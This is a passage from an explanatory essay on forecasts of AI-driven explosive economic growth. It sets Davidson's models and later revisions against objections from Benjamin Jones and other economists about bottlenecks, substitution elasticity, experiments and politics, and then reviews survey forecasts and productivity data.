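Davidson wrote that on another day his 30% might have been 15% or 60%. He was confident only that explosive, steady and slowing growth each had a chance above 10%. The last two factors multiply to 60%, though he would have chosen 75% if he had estimated that step directly. Most of the remaining doubt was about whether the AI would arrive. Someone who now gives the virtual worker a 90% chance of arriving by 2080, and changes nothing else, gets 54%.

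### What he has changed since

The 2021 report covers little of the period between the first capable AI and explosive growth, which Davidson's later work is mostly about. In 2023 he combined Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed for training with a semi-endogenous growth model. According to the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he used the combined model to forecast the time between AI that could automate 20% of human cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate nearly all of it.

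More recently, Davidson has argued that the process could start with AI research, where progress could accelerate before robots replace any factory workers. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three feedback loops and estimates the odds that each could sustain acceleration alone. The odds are about 50% for AI that writes better AI software, about 65% for AI that improves chip technology, and about 80% for AI that increases chip production. The odds are highest for the physical loop, which fits Trammell and Korinek's finding that machines able to build more machines can drive rapid growth even without new ideas.

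In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues turned the idea into a general model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. The 2021 model with partial automation required capital's share to reach 75% in the whole economy, whereas in the newer model a single fast-moving sector can speed up growth in the others.

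This is a large revision, from decades to years, but the six years begin only once software research is completely automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes that automation look less remote. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the paper predicts that they will be able to do most AI research and development within a few years.

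Hammond's worry about research returns also applies to the newer model, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* states it more precisely. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In practice, more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI thinks automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but possibly later than those models imply.

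Much of world output consists of physical things, so faster software research does not by itself make that output grow by 30%. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) therefore describes a second process that starts later and moves more slowly. At first AI directs human workers. Robot factories then build more robot factories without human labour, and nanotechnology eventually takes over from them. The amount of physical labour could eventually double in days.

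In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 conversation, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would set. Such an economy would reach those limits quickly. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, partly because humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. But if energy use doubled whenever output did, a little over twelve doublings would close that gap, which would take about 32 years at 30% annual growth but only three months at one doubling a week.

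## Economists' objections and the evidence so far

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's report and praised its account of the feedback loops. He still thought growth of 30% a year "very unlikely", though he declined to give a probability. He and Davidson then debated the question in two rounds of replies.

### Is one tenfold rise a precedent for another?

Jones has no doubt that growth sped up. If income per person had grown 2% a year in the two centuries before 1870, then in 1670 it would have been about a fiftieth of its 1870 level, too little to keep anyone alive. So growth must have been close to zero for most of history.

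One critic objects to Davidson's use of ratios between growth rates. Davidson treats the rise in annual growth from 0.3% to 3% as some precedent for a rise from 3% to 30%. But if the older rate was really 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% a year plausible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In percentage points, growth has risen by about three whichever older rate is used, while going from 3% to 30% would be a rise of 27 points, which has no close historical precedent.

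Davidson conceded that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. He asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600. One points out that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so they shouldn't dismiss 3%. The other, who sounds more sensible but turns out to be wrong, replies that they only have evidence of a 0.3-point rise, and that 3% growth would mean centuries of progress in a decade.

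This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks 30% growth is too absurd to discuss, and Davidson meant it only as that. It is weak evidence that such growth will happen, because he picked the date knowing what came next. An economist in 1960, when world growth was already above 3%, could have made the same case for 30%, but growth has not reached that rate in the more than sixty years since. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, which stops anyone from choosing an arbitrarily low starting rate. But at 0.03% a year, three doublings take about 7,000 years, so the rule depends on the ancient population figures that Garfinkel distrusts.

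Jones also noted that 30% annual growth would make income roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years (705 times, if growth compounds once a year). American income is now about 100 times the level at which people starve, so the gains in those 25 years would have to be ten times those of all human history. Davidson replied that much of past progress went into feeding more people rather than making each person richer.

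Jones granted that his comparison may have been overstated and said the important question is how long the growth lasts. A century of 30% annual growth would multiply income by 250 billion, which he regards as a singularity in practice. A limited period, "like a decade", seemed more plausible to him. Davidson's forecast requires only a little over ten years of such growth, so the two are closer on this point than their opening statements suggest.

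### Bottlenecks

Jones's main objection goes back to the economist William Baumol. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so overall growth depends increasingly on the slower industries. Agriculture, for example, has become so productive that in 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, and its share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent. Computing is harder to reconcile with Davidson's argument, since the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year without speeding up the economy. Business investment in computer equipment and software has peaked at around 4% of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

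Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built Baumol's idea into a model of AI and growth. In their model, growth can explode if AI automates every task in research and production, but a few tasks that are hard to automate can limit it.

Suppose AI can do only half of all tasks, but does them infinitely well. Let *X* be the output of that half and *Z* the output of the rest, both starting at 1. The formula for machines and workers applies here too, with σ now measuring how easily one task's output can stand in for another's:

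$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}Z^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the *X* term shrinks to nothing as *X* grows. Total output rises from 1 to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

and no further. Benjamin Jones put the gain at only 50%. Davidson used a σ of 2/3, which he understood to be standard, and got a fourfold rise. Jones did not state his σ, but his answer implies about 0.37.

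| σ | Output if the other half stays the same | Output if workers also move there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
| 0.37 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 |

The last column adds the effect of displaced workers moving to other tasks, which neither man counted. If everyone whose work AI takes over moves to the remaining half of the tasks and does them as well as the people already there, the output of those tasks doubles, and so does total output.

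At 30% a year, an economy grows by 50% in a year and a half, fourfold in about five years, and eightfold in less than eight. So at either man's σ, automating half the economy once cannot produce the growth Davidson forecast. AI has to keep moving on to new tasks. Davidson thought it might, because once people had all the services they wanted, AIs could design construction robots or work on extending life.

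Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI trends, took a more optimistic view in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He thought output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. If workers can move freely between tasks, the formula gives a 64-fold increase at Davidson's value of σ, but only a ninefold increase at Jones's value and less than a sixfold increase at 0.2.

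Clancy answered that machines had already taken over work on docks, on assembly lines and in calculation, yet the workers moved to other tasks and growth stayed at about 2%. In his example, automating 1% of research tasks a year frees 1% more people for the rest, which exactly offsets research getting 1% harder. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each replaced a small piece of production and required expensive changes around them, while AI as capable as a person could take over many tasks at once.

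The best evidence on σ favours the lower figures. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford chose 0.3. Published estimates of how easily machines replace workers run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because the estimates also capture firms handing whole tasks over to machines. They add that computers' share of American income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously, which is what one would expect if σ is below 1. This evidence covers only what people buy today, so it can't show how much they would spend on, say, an extra century of life.

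Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls faster growth "distinctly possible" but expects these "weak links" to slow it. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports one of the essay's illustrative calculations, in which GDP rises by 19% if AI replaces half of all economic inputs. That matches the table's first row, where σ is 0.2. Jones and Tonetti get almost the same gain, 18%, from automating a third of GDP with σ at 0.3.

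### How fast the bottlenecks might go

A 19% gain adds less than one percentage point a year to growth if it is spread over twenty years, but about nine if it is spread over two. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as σ, and Jones and Tonetti tried to measure that speed. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took over each one. According to its answers, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

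The two economists reasonably call this a "heroic measurement". Their central figures imply that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If the true rate of automation is half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

They then simulated two futures. In the slow one, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Whether machines will eventually be able to do everything makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. In the fast one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An updated version, which Charles Jones presented in a May 2026 talk with the same title as his essay, has growth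 at 13% by 2040. Jones told his audience that growth could explode, but slowly. Although the model was built to show how bottlenecks delay an explosion, it can still produce one within fifteen years of Roodman's date of 2047.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, shows where the disagreement lies. Jones's σ stops mattering once none of the remaining bottlenecks involves human labour. The blogger expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post offers much less evidence for its robot forecast than Jones and Tonetti offer for σ, but if the robots arrive on that schedule, Jones and Tonetti's slow case is wrong.

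### Equipment, experiments and politics

Some obstacles would remain even if AI could do every task. Benjamin Jones points out that more self-driving cars would not get anyone across town much faster, and might cause traffic jams. Large gains in transport require inventing and building new kinds of vehicle. When aeroplanes replaced horses, the world had to build airports and supply chains and train pilots. An economy growing at 30% would have to go through a bigger change than that within a couple of decades.

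Davidson looked for kinds of growth that need less construction. AIs could supply unlimited medical advice, law, teaching and therapy, and could coach plumbers or factory workers through a job in real time. He also noted that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level in 18 years would mean growth of 30% a year, without any new kinds of products. He thought it would not need much new infrastructure either. That is hard to believe, because people who consume that much buy large houses and a lot of other people's time.

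Jones objected that many countries are poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix those problems. Davidson replied that lack of skills also keeps countries poor. Skilled migrants to poor countries earn nearly as much there as in rich ones, so a large supply of skilled AI labour should raise incomes even under bad governments.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil estimate that hardware matching a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, if AI workers are as productive as American ones, a country that saves 20% of its output could add them fast enough for its economy to grow by more than 30% a year without new technology. The estimate depends on AI software becoming as efficient as the brain, and on builders finding enough land and energy.

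Jones argues that the need for experiments could also slow progress. Any set of facts fits many theories, so AI scientists would need new data to choose between them, and building a bigger Large Hadron Collider, for example, would take years. Davidson does not address this in his replies, though he had already acknowledged that fundamental physics might continue at its present pace. The objection is strongest in fields where tests are slow and expensive, and it has very little force in mathematics or software.

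Jones also expects political resistance, with airlines, pilots, doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions opposing whatever makes them redundant. Davidson suggested that qualified people could approve the AI's work, but Jones replied that the approvals would become the bottleneck. Davidson accepted that politics could delay explosive growth significantly, but not that it could prevent it forever, because one region that allowed it would be enough. A region with 1% of world output, growing at 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%, would match the rest of the world's output in about twenty years. That assumes it could keep buying chips, energy and materials from countries it was overtaking. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that a lasting block would probably require worldwide coordination, but they still count regulation among the main reasons to doubt that explosive growth will happen.

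Most of these objections concern what people want and will put up with. In his review of Davidson's report, Korinek suggested that AIs and robots could themselves consume much of the economy's output. Davidson thought such output could grow at 30% a year for longer than output consumed by people. It would count towards his threshold, although people might see little of it.

### What economists expect

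In 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu each estimated the chance of explosive growth if AI can do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as growth per person at ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance at 10–20% and Besiroglu at 65%. Davidson's figures imply a 60% chance of growth that meets his higher threshold, once a virtual worker exists. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

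Economists as a group expect much slower growth. When Peter Christensen and colleagues surveyed growth experts in 2018, the average forecast for growth in world income per person was 2.1% a year to 2100, and no respondent gave growth above 6% at least a 10% chance. The survey did not mention AI, so respondents may not have considered its effect on growth.

The newer *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about AI directly, with funding from Open Philanthropy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sample included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%.

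The respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, costs no more and is as reliable. Autonomous AI researchers in this scenario finish years of work in months or days. Under these assumptions, the economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year for 2050, so doubts about AI progress don't explain their caution. On average they gave 61% odds to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The scenario specifies what AI can do but not how widely firms use it, so adoption could still be slow. But twenty years is a long time for firms to leave such AI unused, and 3.5% looks low unless the remaining tasks are very hard to automate. Some respondents evidently agreed, since the range of forecasts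 was much wider in this scenario than in the ordinary one.

Economists at an AI company have modelled a much faster path. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and American growth reaches 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. They present both scenarios as illustrations and do not estimate how likely either one is.

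### Signs so far

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, proposed seven tests for whether an economic singularity is approaching, including whether productivity growth is speeding up and whether capital's share of income is rising. Most of the tests came out negative.

American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004, according to Syverson (2026) in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Growth may have picked up since then. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Noahpinion, estimates 2.7% for 2025, but Martha Gimbel, who studies AI and the labour market, doubts that this reflects a real change. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, productivity grew no faster in that one year than it did during the internet boom.

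Capital's share has risen more clearly. In the data Jones and Tonetti use, it rose from 33% of American private business income in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 75%, the threshold in Davidson's model of partial automation, around 2107. Computers cannot account for the rise, because their share of income fell over the same years.

None of this looks like the start of an explosion, even though AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Bottlenecks can explain this. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by at most about 2% if σ is no higher than a half. Davidson's argument does not predict much growth yet either, because it requires far wider automation. Jones and Tonetti's fast case is easier to check because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual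 rate, and passes 6% by 2030.
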